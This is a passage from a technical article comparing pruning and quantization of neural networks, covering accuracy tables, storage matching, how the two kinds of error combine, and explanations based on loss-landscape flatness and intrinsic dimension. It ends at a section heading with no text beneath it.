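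But size alone doesn't determine the loss. ViT-S and DeiT-S have layers of the same width, yet Sun and colleagues found that with 3-bit weights and activations, ViT-S lost 13.99 points and DeiT-S lost 8.30. The two networks differ mainly in their training, which evidently affects how much accuracy they lose when their weights are rounded.

The table gives points lost on ImageNet. The post-training figures for transformers at 8 bits come from Levy and colleagues, except for ViT-S. Those for ViT-S at 8 bits and for all transformers at 4 and 3 bits come from Sun and colleagues. The post-training figures for ternary weights come from Li and colleagues, and those for convolutional networks come from PyTorch and from Xia and colleagues. The trained figures come from Chen and colleagues and from Ruciński and colleagues, who collected the DeiT-S results at W4A4, W2A2 and W1A1 from earlier papers.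 The 8-bit results for DeiT-B and Swin-S use baselines of 81.85% and 83.20%.

| Method | Network | Full-precision accuracy | W8A8 | W4A4 | W3A3 | W2A2 | W1.58A8 | W1A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | DeiT-T | 72.21% | 0.82 | 4.84 | 15.73 | – | – | – |
| | DeiT-S | 79.85% | 0.58 | 2.51 | 8.30 | – | 9.72 | – |
| | DeiT-B | 81.80% | 0.45 | 1.27 | 4.60 | – | 3.73 | – |
| | ViT-S | 81.39% | 1.04 | 3.57 | 13.99 | – | 12.94 | – |
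| | Swin-S | 83.23% | 0.40 | 1.22 | 5.13 | – | 7.00 | – |
| | ResNet-18 | 69.77% | – | 1.94 | – | 18.15 | – | – |
| | ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.21 | 1.84 | – | 17.07 | – | – |
| | MobileNetV2 | 71.88% | – | 13.31 | – | 65.76 | – | – |
| Trained with rounding | DeiT-T (Chen and colleagues) | 73.8% | – | 0.72 | 4.00 | 17.49 | – | – |
| | DeiT-T (Ruciński and colleagues) | 72.19% | – | – | – | – | 9.19 | – |
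| | DeiT-S | 79.86% | – | gain of 1.24 | – | 7.8 | 2.39 | 39.0 |
| | Swin-T | 81.0% | – | gain of 0.98 | gain of 0.02 | 5.14 | – | – |

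## Pruning and quantization compared at equal storage, and combined

At equal storage, quantization usually preserves more accuracy than pruning. Rounding introduces a small error in every weight, while pruning introduces a large error in the weights it removes. Pruning does best at the equivalent of two or three bits per weight, but counting the mask's storage removes most of that advantage in image classifiers. The two methods combine well at moderate settings, but using both aggressively can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses.

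### Matching the storage

Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, started from 16-bit weights, because networks generally lose no accuracy going from 32 bits to 16. Quantizing to $b$ bits leaves $b/16$ of the original size. Pruning gives the same size if it keeps $b/16$ of the weights at 16 bits, so the matching sparsity is

$$s = 1 - \frac{b}{16}$$

This pairs 8 bits with 50% sparsity, 4 bits with 75% and 2 bits with 87.5%.

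The formula leaves out the mask. At one bit per position, the mask adds only 6.25% to a dense 16-bit network, but it stays the same size as more weights are removed. At 87.5% sparsity, the remaining weights average two bits per position, and the mask adds a third bit. A pruned network with a one-bit mask is therefore always as large as a network quantized to one bit more than the formula gives. Better encodings shrink the mask somewhat. If the zeros are scattered at random, the shortest possible record of their positions takes 0.81 bits per position at 75% sparsity and 0.54 at 87.5%. Without special encoding, pruning saves no storage, because an ordinary file gives a zero as much space as any other weight (*EdgeMark*, 2025).

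The formula also ignores that quantized networks could be stored more compactly, and both omissions favour pruning. When Kuzmin and colleagues rounded the weights of PyTorch's pretrained models, 13% became zero at 8 bits, 35% at 4 bits and 59% at 2 bits. A code with shorter entries for common values could therefore save space.

### Many small errors or a few large ones

Kuzmin and colleagues measured the damage to the weights as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

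$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(W - F(W))^2]}$$

where $F(W)$ is the weight after pruning or rounding. Ten more decibels mean a squared error ten times smaller. For weights that follow a bell curve, 4-bit rounding gives 19.1 decibels and 75% pruning gives 5.6. The squared error is therefore about 1.2% of the weights' variance with rounding and 28% with pruning.

An example with eight weights shows why. At 16 bits each, they take 128 bits. In 32 bits, we can store either all eight weights at 4 bits each or the two largest at 16 bits each. Adjacent values on the 4-bit grid in this example are 0.14 apart.

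| Weight | Rounded to 4 bits | Error | Pruned to 75% sparsity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.84 | 0.04 | −0.80 | 0 |
| −0.47 | −0.42 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.47 |
| −0.31 | −0.28 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.0095 | | 0.71 |

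Pruning uses all the available storage to keep two weights at higher precision than necessary. It therefore has to remove the weights −0.47 and 0.55, which are too large to be negligible.

An outlier can reverse the result. If the last weight were 9.8 instead of 0.98, pruning would still keep it exactly, and the squared error would stay at 0.71. The 4-bit grid would need a step of about 1.4, which would round six of the other seven weights to zero and raise the squared error to 1.07.

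To see how common this is, Kuzmin and colleagues repeated the calculation for a heavy-tailed distribution and varied how far its tails reached. They measured the tails by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a bell curve. Quantization usually did better at moderate compression, even with many outliers. Pruning did better only when the tails were heavy and compression was very strong, at about two or three bits per weight. Weight tensors from 46 PyTorch models and three language models followed the same pattern.

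These calculations treat all weight errors as equally harmful and let neither method adjust the remaining weights. Kuzmin and colleagues therefore also compared the error in a layer's output, for layers from MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-lite, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The best choice of rounded or pruned weights is too hard to compute for a full layer, and comparing two imperfect search methods might only show which search was better. So they cut the layers into slices with 32 to 36 inputs. For pruning, they found the exact optimum for each slice, which took up to six weeks of processor time for some layers. For quantization, they calculated a lower bound on the error and the error a practical method achieved.

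If the practical quantization method has a smaller error on a slice than the best possible pruning, no future pruning method can reverse the ranking for that slice. This was true of most slices at moderate compression. At high compression the two methods' errors were closer, and the ranking sometimes depended on the search method.

### The comparison after fine-tuning

Kuzmin and colleagues then fine-tuned nine networks for image classification, object detection, image segmentation and language modelling. They made two versions of each network, one pruned gradually by magnitude and the other quantized by training with the rounding in place and one learned scale per tensor. Both versions trained for the same number of epochs, usually 20, and kept activations at full precision. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

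| Network (original accuracy) | Method | 8 bits or 50% sparse | 4 bits or 75% | 3 bits or 81% | 2 bits or 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (69.7%) | Quantized | 70.5% | 70.0% | 68.9% | 67.3% |
| | Pruned | 70.3% | 69.3% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-50 (76.1%) | Quantized | 76.4% | 76.2% | 75.5% | 72.3% |
| | Pruned | 76.6% | 75.9% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| MobileNetV2 (71.7%) | Quantized | 71.9% | 70.9% | 68.6% | 59.1% |
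| | Pruned | 68.1% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| MobileNetV3-small (67.4%) | Quantized | 67.7% | 64.7% | 60.8% | 50.5% |
| | Pruned | 65.6% | 56.1% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-lite (75.4%) | Quantized | 75.2% | 74.0% | 71.5% | 60.9% |
| | Pruned | 72.5% | 56.4% | 44.5% | 27.1% |
| Vision transformer (81.3%) | Quantized | 81.5% | 80.4% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| | Pruned | 76.6% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 69.4% |

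They compared the two methods on nine networks at every width from 8 bits down to 2, for a total of 63 comparisons. Quantization did better in 60. The other three were all on ResNet-50, where pruning did better at the 8-bit and 2-bit levels and tied at 7 bits. Since removing whole channels or fixed patterns is a restricted form of removing individual weights, quantization should also beat structured pruning wherever it beats unstructured pruning.

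Pruned ResNet-50 beats the quantized version by two points at 2 bits per weight only if the storage for the pruning mask is ignored. A mask of one bit per weight brings the pruned network to three bits per weight, and at that size the quantized network scores 75.5% and the pruned one 74.3%. With an ideal encoding of the mask, their accuracy would be roughly equal.

The short fine-tuning put pruning at a disadvantage. Kuznedelev and colleagues lost only 0.29 points at 90% sparsity on ResNet-50 after 500 epochs. When Kuzmin and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning, the 75% sparse vision transformer rose from 72.4% to 76.3%, while the 4-bit one rose only from 80.4% to 80.8%. On ResNet-50, pruning moved ahead of quantization at most sizes. Kuzmin and colleagues' results are therefore a good guide for someone who can fine-tune for 20 epochs, but they don't settle which method wins after very long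 training. Comparing the long-trained sparse networks with a 2-bit ResNet-50 trained for 500 epochs would be more informative.

A similar crossover appears outside image classification. In *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), a full language model quantized to 3 bits matched or beat larger files made by pruning whole blocks and storing the rest at 8 bits. A pruned model at 4 to 5 bits beat the full model at 2 bits on one of two programming tests and tied it on the other.

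### Deep Compression

Pruning and quantization can be combined. In *Deep Compression*, Han, Mao and Dally (2015) pruned AlexNet to 11% of its 61 million weights and retrained it. They then clustered each layer's remaining weights and replaced each weight with a value shared by its cluster. Each convolutional layer had 256 shared values and each of the other layers had 32, so each weight could be stored as an 8-bit or 5-bit pointer into a table of those values. They adjusted the shared values with further training, then used Huffman coding to give the shortest codes to the most common pointers and positions of the remaining weights.

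Pruning and shared values shrank the file from 240 MB to 8.9 MB, and adding Huffman coding brought it to 6.9 MB, a 35-fold reduction. Top-1 accuracy stayed at 57.22%. With either pruning or quantization alone, accuracy began to fall significantly when the network shrank below about 8% of its original size. Using both reduced it to about 3% of its original size without loss of accuracy.

These sizes include the positions of the remaining weights. Han and colleagues stored the distance from one remaining weight to the next, usually in 4 bits, and the positions took up about as much space as the weights. Positions take up a larger share of the storage when each weight is stored in fewer bits. In a 90% sparse ResNet-50 with 8-bit weights, a simple mask marking the positions would take more space than the weights, though the whole network would still be about 18 times smaller than the 32-bit original.

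AlexNet was unusually easy to compress. About 59 million of its weights were in three fully connected layers, and pruning removed 91% of the weights in the two largest. Four of its five convolutional layers kept 35 to 38% of their weights, and the first kept 84%. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, which holds 8% of the network's weights, so it isn't reasonable to expect a 35-fold reduction in later networks.

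### Why the errors combined so mildly

Han and colleagues attribute the result to the smaller number of weights left to quantize. Pruned AlexNet had 6.7 million weights instead of 60 million, and the same number of shared values fits a smaller set more closely. Pruning also leaves no weights near zero, so no shared values are needed there.

With an ordinary grid the errors also fall on different weights. If pruning comes first and the grid stays the same, the total squared error is

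$$\lVert w - \hat{w} \rVert^2 = \sum_{\text{removed}} w_i^2 + \sum_{\text{kept}} e_i^2$$

where $e_i$ is the rounding error of weight $i$. A removed weight has no rounding error of its own, because zero is on the grid. In the eight-weight example, removing the four smallest weights gives a squared error of 0.185 and rounding all eight gives 0.0095. Doing both gives 0.189, slightly less than the sum.

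Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues proved in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) that if magnitude pruning comes before quantization and the largest weight sets the scale of the quantization grid, the combined error in the weights is no larger than the sum of the two separate errors. Magnitude pruning never removes the largest weight, so the grid doesn't change. The guarantee doesn't extend to a layer's output, where errors in weights and activations multiply.

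Combining pruning with quantization looks better than it is if the storage for the mask isn't counted. Keeping half of the eight weights at 4 bits each takes an average of two bits per weight and gives an error of 0.189, compared with 0.35 for a 2-bit grid with a step of 0.7. But the mask adds one bit per weight, and at three bits per weight, a grid with a step of 0.3 has an error of only 0.06. Kuzmin and colleagues found that mild pruning improved the trade-off for quantized ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, but they also left the mask out of the storage count.

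### Which method should come first

Harma and colleagues recommend pruning before quantizing, because rounding can erase the differences between weights that magnitude pruning relies on. If two weights are 3.9 and 4.0 and both round to 4, pruning may then remove the larger one. In their experiments on language models, pruning first did much better, but the two procedures also differed in training. The networks pruned first were fine-tuned without rounding and quantized at the end, while the others were trained with both pruning and rounding in place, which was often unstable. When the pruning scores also used the activations, the order made little difference.

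In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose starting with whichever method does less damage. In their tests of ResNet-18 and DeiT-B on ImageNet, without fine-tuning, the accuracy gained by quantizing first instead of pruning first grew as pruning became more damaging relative to quantization.

Their proof considers the parts of a network that survive in one order but not in the other. Suppose a good pruning method would remove layer A from the original network, but rounding shifts the scores so that the method removes layer B instead, which does more damage. Milder rounding causes fewer such swaps, so quantizing first does less harm. By this argument alone, quantizing first could at best break even. Kim and colleagues nevertheless report that it often had a slight advantage in language models and a larger one in image classifiers. Something outside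 the proof must contribute, perhaps that the second method can correct errors left by the first.

Full retraining can reverse the advantage, since the compressed weights then serve only as a starting point, so convenience may matter more. *QP-SNN* (2025), which compresses networks whose neurons communicate in discrete spikes, quantizes first so that it can evaluate filters for pruning at their final precision. This order also saves a round of training.

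Rotating values before compression can help quantization but hurt pruning. Rotation evens out large and small values, which reduces rounding error, but magnitude-based pruning needs small values to remove. When Kim and colleagues pruned a language model to 40% sparsity, applying a Hadamard rotation first raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 8.5 to 98.2.

### Do the losses still add up in newer classifiers?

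Harma and colleagues tested this by subtracting the accuracy lost to pruning alone and to quantization alone from the dense network's accuracy, then comparing the result with the accuracy of the network that was both pruned and quantized. They fine-tuned the pruned networks and then quantized weights and activations in one step. The 1:4 pattern keeps one weight in each group of four. The 4-bit format gives each block of 64 numbers its own scale.

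| Network | Sparsity | Precision | Accuracy if losses add | Measured accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (81.70% dense) | 50% | 8-bit | 80.98% | 81.03% | +0.05 |
| | 1:4 | 8-bit | 73.18% | 72.90% | −0.28 |
| | 50% | 4-bit | 72.07% | 73.38% | +1.31 |
| | 75% | 4-bit | 68.29% | 66.84% | −1.45 |
| | 1:4 | 4-bit | 64.27% | 59.58% | −4.69 |
| ResNet-50 (76.97% dense) | 50% | 8-bit | 76.19% | 76.06% | −0.13 |
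| | 1:4 | 8-bit | 73.77% | 73.89% | +0.12 |

At 8 bits, the combined loss is almost exactly the sum of the losses from pruning and quantization alone. At 4 bits, the half-pruned transformer did better than that sum predicts, possibly because it had received extra fine-tuning, but the two sparser ones did worse. This fits the accuracy curves of one-shot pruning, which are flat at first and then steep. Pruning and quantization that a network tolerates separately can together push it onto the steep part. The rounding method was also crude by current standards. At 4 bits it lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by nine points before any pruning, whereas Sun and colleagues lost 1.27 points on DeiT-B, a network of the same size. A better method would probably leave more room for pruning.

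Removing whole layers also combines well with quantization. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that dropping layers from DINOv2 and storing the rest at 4 bits reduced its weights from 4,335 to 394 MB. Pruning reduced the size by a factor of 1.4 and quantization by a factor of 7.9. Quantizing the pruned networks, to 4 bits for DINOv2 and 8 bits for two other transformers, did not meaningfully reduce accuracy on all but one of the datasets tested. The quantization methods tried did not preserve DINOv3's accuracy.

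Training with both methods can avoid the loss. *CoDeQ* (2025) rounds every weight within a range around zero, called the "dead zone", to zero, so the same step quantizes and prunes. With 4-bit weights, ViT-S reached 82.13% on ImageNet, 0.75 points above its full-precision baseline, with 8.55% of the original bit operations (multiplications weighted by the precision of the numbers involved). Most of the saving came from quantization, since going from 32-bit to 4-bit weights without pruning would reduce bit operations to 12.5% of the original if the activations stayed at full precision. A version with different precisions in different layers used 6.83% of the bit operations and scored 81.26%, 0.12 points below the baseline.

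## The explanation that most changes to the weights barely affect the output

Changing a trained network's weights raises the loss steeply in a few directions of weight space and hardly at all in most others. A small, fairly random change, such as rounding the weights to 8 bits, therefore raises the loss only slightly. This argument explains less of why pruning 90% of the weights works, because pruning that many is a much larger change and far from random.

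### Steep and flat directions

A direction in weight space is a recipe for changing many weights together, such as raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount. Near a minimum of the loss, the Hessian determines how much a small change costs. It has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, whose costs simply add up:

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$$

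Here $c_i$ is the distance moved along direction $i$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in that direction. The full list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) describes a pattern that earlier researchers had measured, in which a few eigenvalues usually become large during training while the rest stay near zero.

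Two weights are enough to show what this implies. Suppose the loss is

$$L = 10\,(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + 0.01\,(w_1 - w_2 - 0.6)^2$$

which is lowest at $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 0.2$. Moving both weights the same way is steep, with an eigenvalue of 40. Moving them in opposite ways is flat, with an eigenvalue of 0.04.

| Change | New weights | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the first by 0.1, lower the second by 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.0004 |
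| Raise both by 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Remove the second | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 |
| Remove the second and raise the first to 1 | 1.0 and 0 | 0.0016 |

This loss depends almost entirely on the sum of the two weights, so one of them is redundant. But the flat direction is a combination of both weights, so removing one barely affects the loss only if the other changes to keep the sum the same.

Rounding errors are roughly random, and a random change to many weights lies mostly along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. If every weight receives an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the loss rises on average by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\sum_i \lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss along direction $i$. Suppose a network has a million weights, with curvature 100 in ten directions and zero in the rest. A random change of total length 1 raises its loss by 0.0005 on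 average, whereas a change of the same length along one of the ten steep directions raises it by 50. Learned rounding can raise the loss even less than random errors do, because it rounds weights so that their errors cancel.

Pruning changes each removed weight by $-w_i$, so every change is towards zero, and together the changes weaken the signals that pass through a layer. Rounding, by contrast, moves weights up about as often as down. There is no reason to expect a change as systematic as pruning to avoid the steep directions, and the signal collapse after heavy one-shot pruning suggests that it doesn't.

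### How many directions the data determine

Maddox and colleagues count the steep directions with a quantity called effective dimensionality:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

An eigenvalue much larger than the constant $z$ adds about 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds about 0. With $z = 1$, the two-weight example has an effective dimensionality of 1.01.

To see what the flat directions do, Maddox and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a two-dimensional spiral. With 2,181 weights, it was small enough for them to compute every eigenvector. The loss looked constant across the 2,000 flattest directions. When they moved the weights by about half the length of the weight vector, using only the 500 flattest directions, every point kept its predicted label. Moving the weights about a hundred times less along the three steepest directions substantially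 changed the boundary between the classes.

This is direct evidence for the explanation, in a toy network. It shows that the predicted labels stay the same, which matters more for top-1 accuracy than a constant loss. But it doesn't mean that one could delete 2,000 of the 2,181 weights, because each flat direction is a combination of many weights.

For a larger classifier, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they found that effective dimensionality and test loss both fell as the network became wider, once it was wide enough to fit the training images almost perfectly. So extra weights can leave a network less sensitive to changes in its weights, which is encouraging for compression. The absolute values of effective dimensionality mean little, because the calculation used only the 100 largest eigenvalues. Each adds at most 1, so the result could not exceed 100.

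### Training in a random subspace

One can also count the directions a task needs without computing any curvature. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted training to a small random slice of weight space:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P v$$

The starting weights $\theta_0$ and the matrix $P$ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $v$, each of which shifts all the network's weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that gives a good solution. For example, if a problem with 1,000 weights requires only that each of ten groups of weights add up to a given total, its intrinsic dimension is ten.

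| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet, SqueezeNet (a compact network) | 1,248,424 | more than 500,000 |

The contrast between true and random labels fits the idea that classifying real photographs uses only part of a network's capacity. Li and colleagues also trained 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths on MNIST. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every added weight added a dimension to the set of solutions.

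These numbers are weaker evidence about compression without loss, because a solution counted as "good" if it reached 90% of the baseline's performance, which on CIFAR-10 meant about 50% accuracy. For a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, a loss of 7.6 points would still count as good. When Li and colleagues tried to match a well-tuned baseline fully, the intrinsic dimension could rise nearly to the number of weights. The one ImageNet result is only a lower limit, and it is already 40% of the number of weights.

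The method also starts from random weights, so it measures how widely good solutions are spread through weight space rather than how flat the loss is around one of them. The networks it produces are dense, so although the MNIST network can be stored as 750 numbers and two random seeds, a computer has to rebuild all 199,210 weights to run it.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, gave the idea an exact definition: the smallest dimension at which a random plane is certain to meet the set of perfect solutions. They then calculated it for a case where the difficulty of the task is under control, in which a two-layer "student" network learns to copy a smaller "teacher". With $D$ inputs, $R$ neurons in the teacher and $M$ in the student, and unlimited data,

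$$R(D-2) + M \;\le\; d_{\text{int}} \;\le\; R(D+1) + M$$

For 10 inputs, a teacher with 20 neurons and a student with 100, the intrinsic dimension is between 260 and 320, while the student has 1,200 weights. Adding a neuron to the student adds 12 weights but raises both bounds by only one. This supports the finding of Li and colleagues, at least for shallow networks.

In experiments with 30 or 50 inputs, training needed more dimensions than the upper limit. The random planes contained perfect solutions, but gradient descent failed to find good ones. Araya and colleagues also pruned the students by magnitude. This needed many more weights than the random planes needed dimensions, but often fewer when pruning was combined with fine-tuning. A well-chosen set of individual weights can therefore be easier to train than a random plane with the same number of dimensions, which could not have been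 predicted from the size of the solution set.

### Bounds on test error from compressed size

Compression can also give a guarantee about new images. Suppose a network fits into $b$ bits, under a code that someone fixed before seeing the training images. The simplest bound of this kind holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $n$ training images:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

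Only $2^b$ different networks can be described in $b$ bits, so if $b$ is small compared with the number of training images $n$, it is unlikely that any of these networks fits the images well by luck.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a more refined bound to obtain the first meaningful guarantees for networks of practical size, with only ordinary training followed by compression. The guarantees were far from tight. According to the paper, a tight guarantee for a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would require compressing the network to about 30 KiB, roughly a tenth of the size the paper achieved.

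The simple formula gives similar results. At 30 KiB the square root is 0.26, so the bound on the error is 10% + 26% = 36%, close to the true 30%. At ten times that size the bound is 92%, only slightly better than guessing. A 90% sparse ResNet-50 with 8-bit weights takes nearly six million bytes, which puts the bound above 300%. The compression that engineers find useful is much too mild for this kind of bound to guarantee anything.

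The bound is more informative when used in reverse, to infer from a network's poor generalization how large its compressed form must be. The network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels fitted 95% of them but scored at chance on new images. The bound implies that it almost certainly can't be compressed below about 400,000 bytes by any method. It sets no such minimum for networks trained on true labels, because they generalize.

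*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) tightened the bounds, found that networks trained on structured data are much more compressible than previously thought, and concluded that compression alone can explain many of their generalization properties. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, object that a tight bound can still be a poor explanation. They computed an older measure from the same family for ResNet-50s trained on MNIST, on photographs of clothing and on CIFAR-10. Its values were nearly identical for the three datasets, although the test errors clearly differed. They consider the 2022 bound fragile too.

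The bound takes the compressed size as an input, so it explains why a compressible network should do well on new images but not why the network was compressible. Flat directions are only one possible reason for its compressibility.

### Redundancy that pruning does not reach

If most directions are flat, pruning should be able to use them. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, tested how much of this redundancy it actually reaches. They started from a loss that compares a changed network with the trained one instead of with the labels:

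$$L_{\text{beh}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{x} \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_*}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_*$ are the trained weights and $f$ is the list of outputs for one of $n$ example inputs $x$. This loss is zero at the trained weights, so its slope there is zero too, even if training stopped early. The outputs change fastest along the eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian that have the largest eigenvalues.

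Matveev and colleagues then rebuilt the network from these directions. They started from all weights at zero in one set of experiments and from the weights before training in another, and added back only the part of the trained weights that lies along the $k$ steepest directions. The behavioral recovery rank is the smallest $k$ that restores a chosen level of performance.

The first experiments again used a teacher and a student. The teacher had 10 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and the student had between 3 and 20 hidden neurons. Each neuron added to the student brought 21 more weights. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions. Beyond the teacher's width, each raised it by only 1.7. Matveev and colleagues estimated from the data that the growth slowed at 9.5 neurons, close to the teacher's 10. Once the student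 had enough neurons for the task, extra weights added almost only flat directions.

That result holds for moderate tolerances. When the copy had to be nearly perfect, the rank kept growing with width, probably because many directions with small but nonzero curvature began to matter. Compressing a classifier while losing less than one point of accuracy may well be closer to this strict case.

Matveev and colleagues pruned the same students without retraining, removing weights by magnitude, by the Optimal Brain Damage score, or by deleting whole neurons. The number of weights they had to keep didn't track the recovery rank, and it kept growing once the students were wider than the teacher. Ranking each direction by its curvature times the square of the trained weights' component along it, instead of by curvature alone, roughly halved the recovery rank. All three pruning methods had to keep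 more weights than this lower rank at every width.

The two-weight example shows how such a gap can arise. Each eigenvector can combine weights from the whole network, while pruning has to remove weights or neurons one at a time. Letting the remaining weights compensate should therefore close part of the gap. Matveev and colleagues tested this by recalculating the output layer with a formula after each removal, without further training, and the gap did partly close. The number of weights left after deleting whole neurons stopped growing with width. It still grew with the other two methods, and all three counts stayed above the lower version of the recovery rank.

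So the gap comes partly from the lack of any repair and partly from the restriction to individual weights and neurons. The recovery rank isn't a practical form of compression, because each eigenvector has as many entries as the network has weights. Storing even two of them takes more space than storing the network.

The results on MNIST were less favourable to the explanation. Matveev and colleagues trained five fully connected networks with between 26,506 and 152,970 weights, one run for each size. Final accuracy varied only from 95.3% to 97.1%, but the number of directions needed to reach a fixed accuracy of up to 92% grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. It remained a small fraction of the total, and all three pruning methods again kept more weights than the number of directions needed.

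This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that the intrinsic dimension on MNIST barely changed with network size. Both can be right, because they measured different things. A random subspace can contain an adequate solution even if the solution that ordinary training finds is spread over many more directions. If that is what happens, a wide network trained on MNIST uses its extra directions even though the task could be done without them, and removing them requires moving to a different solution.

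### Training for flatness before pruning

If flatness makes networks easier to prune, training for flatness should help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built this into a pruning method by looking for weights that solve

$$\min_{\lVert x\rVert_0 \le d}\;\max_{\lVert \epsilon\rVert \le \rho} f(x + \epsilon)$$

In words, at most $d$ of the weights $x$ may be nonzero, and the loss $f$ should stay low even after the most harmful shift $\epsilon$ of length $\rho$. At each step, the software moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. It also pulls the weights towards the nearest sparse network, and at the end it sets the smallest ones to zero. The only correction after that is to recompute the batch normalization statistics.

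The table compares SAFE with gradual magnitude pruning and with ADMM, an earlier method that pulls the weights towards a sparse network as SAFE does but doesn't optimize for flatness. The networks have twice the usual number of channels.

| Network and dataset | Method | 90% sparse | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Gradual | 92.94% | 91.81% | 89.42% | 85.15% | 75.83% |
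| | ADMM | 91.88% | 89.96% | 86.96% | 82.25% | 73.72% |
| | SAFE | 93.44% | 92.59% | 89.58% | 87.47% | 79.55% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | Gradual | 71.69% | 69.10% | 65.15% | 58.10% | 42.93% |
| | ADMM | 70.85% | 68.74% | 63.75% | 49.13% | 12.34% |
| | SAFE | 73.89% | 72.33% | 67.74% | 62.77% | 51.45% |

SAFE does best throughout, and its lead is largest at extreme sparsity on the harder dataset. It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from flatness, because SAFE also strengthens the pull towards sparsity gradually. When Lee and colleagues kept the pull constant, ResNet-20 scored 92.13% at 90% sparsity and 90.78% at 95%, only 0.25 and 0.82 points better than ADMM. Training for flatness often makes dense networks more accurate too, so some of the remaining gain may be unrelated to pruning. Lee and colleagues confirmed that SAFE lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but only for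 a small network on MNIST, and they didn't test any classifier on ImageNet.

A variant of SAFE adds the gradient at the pruned version of the current weights, so that training also improves the network that will remain after pruning. This raised ResNet-20's accuracy at 99.5% sparsity from 79.55% to 85.85%, but made no improvement at 95%. CrAM+, a related method that combines gradients from the dense and the pruned weights, beat plain SAFE at all four sparsities from 95% to 99.5%. At these sparsities the pruned network is far from the dense one, and training the pruned network directly seems to help more than flattening the loss around the dense one.

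### Does flatness survive a change of scale?

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and co-workers raised a well-known objection to arguments from flatness, based on the same rescaling that equalized the channels of MobileNetV2. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but it divides the curvature for the incoming weights by 100 and multiplies the curvature for the outgoing weights by 100. The same classifier can therefore look flat or sharp, depending on how its weights are scaled.

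The objection is correct, and it affects several of the measurements above. Maddox and colleagues compare effective dimensionality only between networks parameterized in the same way. Matveev and colleagues show that rescaling changes the eigenvectors and can change the recovery rank, but not the number of exactly flat directions. Rescaling accounts for one such direction per hidden neuron. In the teacher-student experiments, this is one for every 21 weights, far too few to explain why the recovery rank grew so slowly.

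The damage from compression, though, depends on the curvature and the size of the change together. Removing an incoming weight raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h w^2$. After the rescaling, $h$ is 100 times smaller and $w^2$ is 100 times larger, so the increase is the same. The same holds for rounding if the neuron's incoming weights have their own grid, because the grid's step grows with the weights. But rescaling can change how much damage is done by magnitude pruning or by a grid shared across the whole layer, which is why equalizing the channels helped MobileNetV2.

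### From 8-bit rounding to 90% pruning

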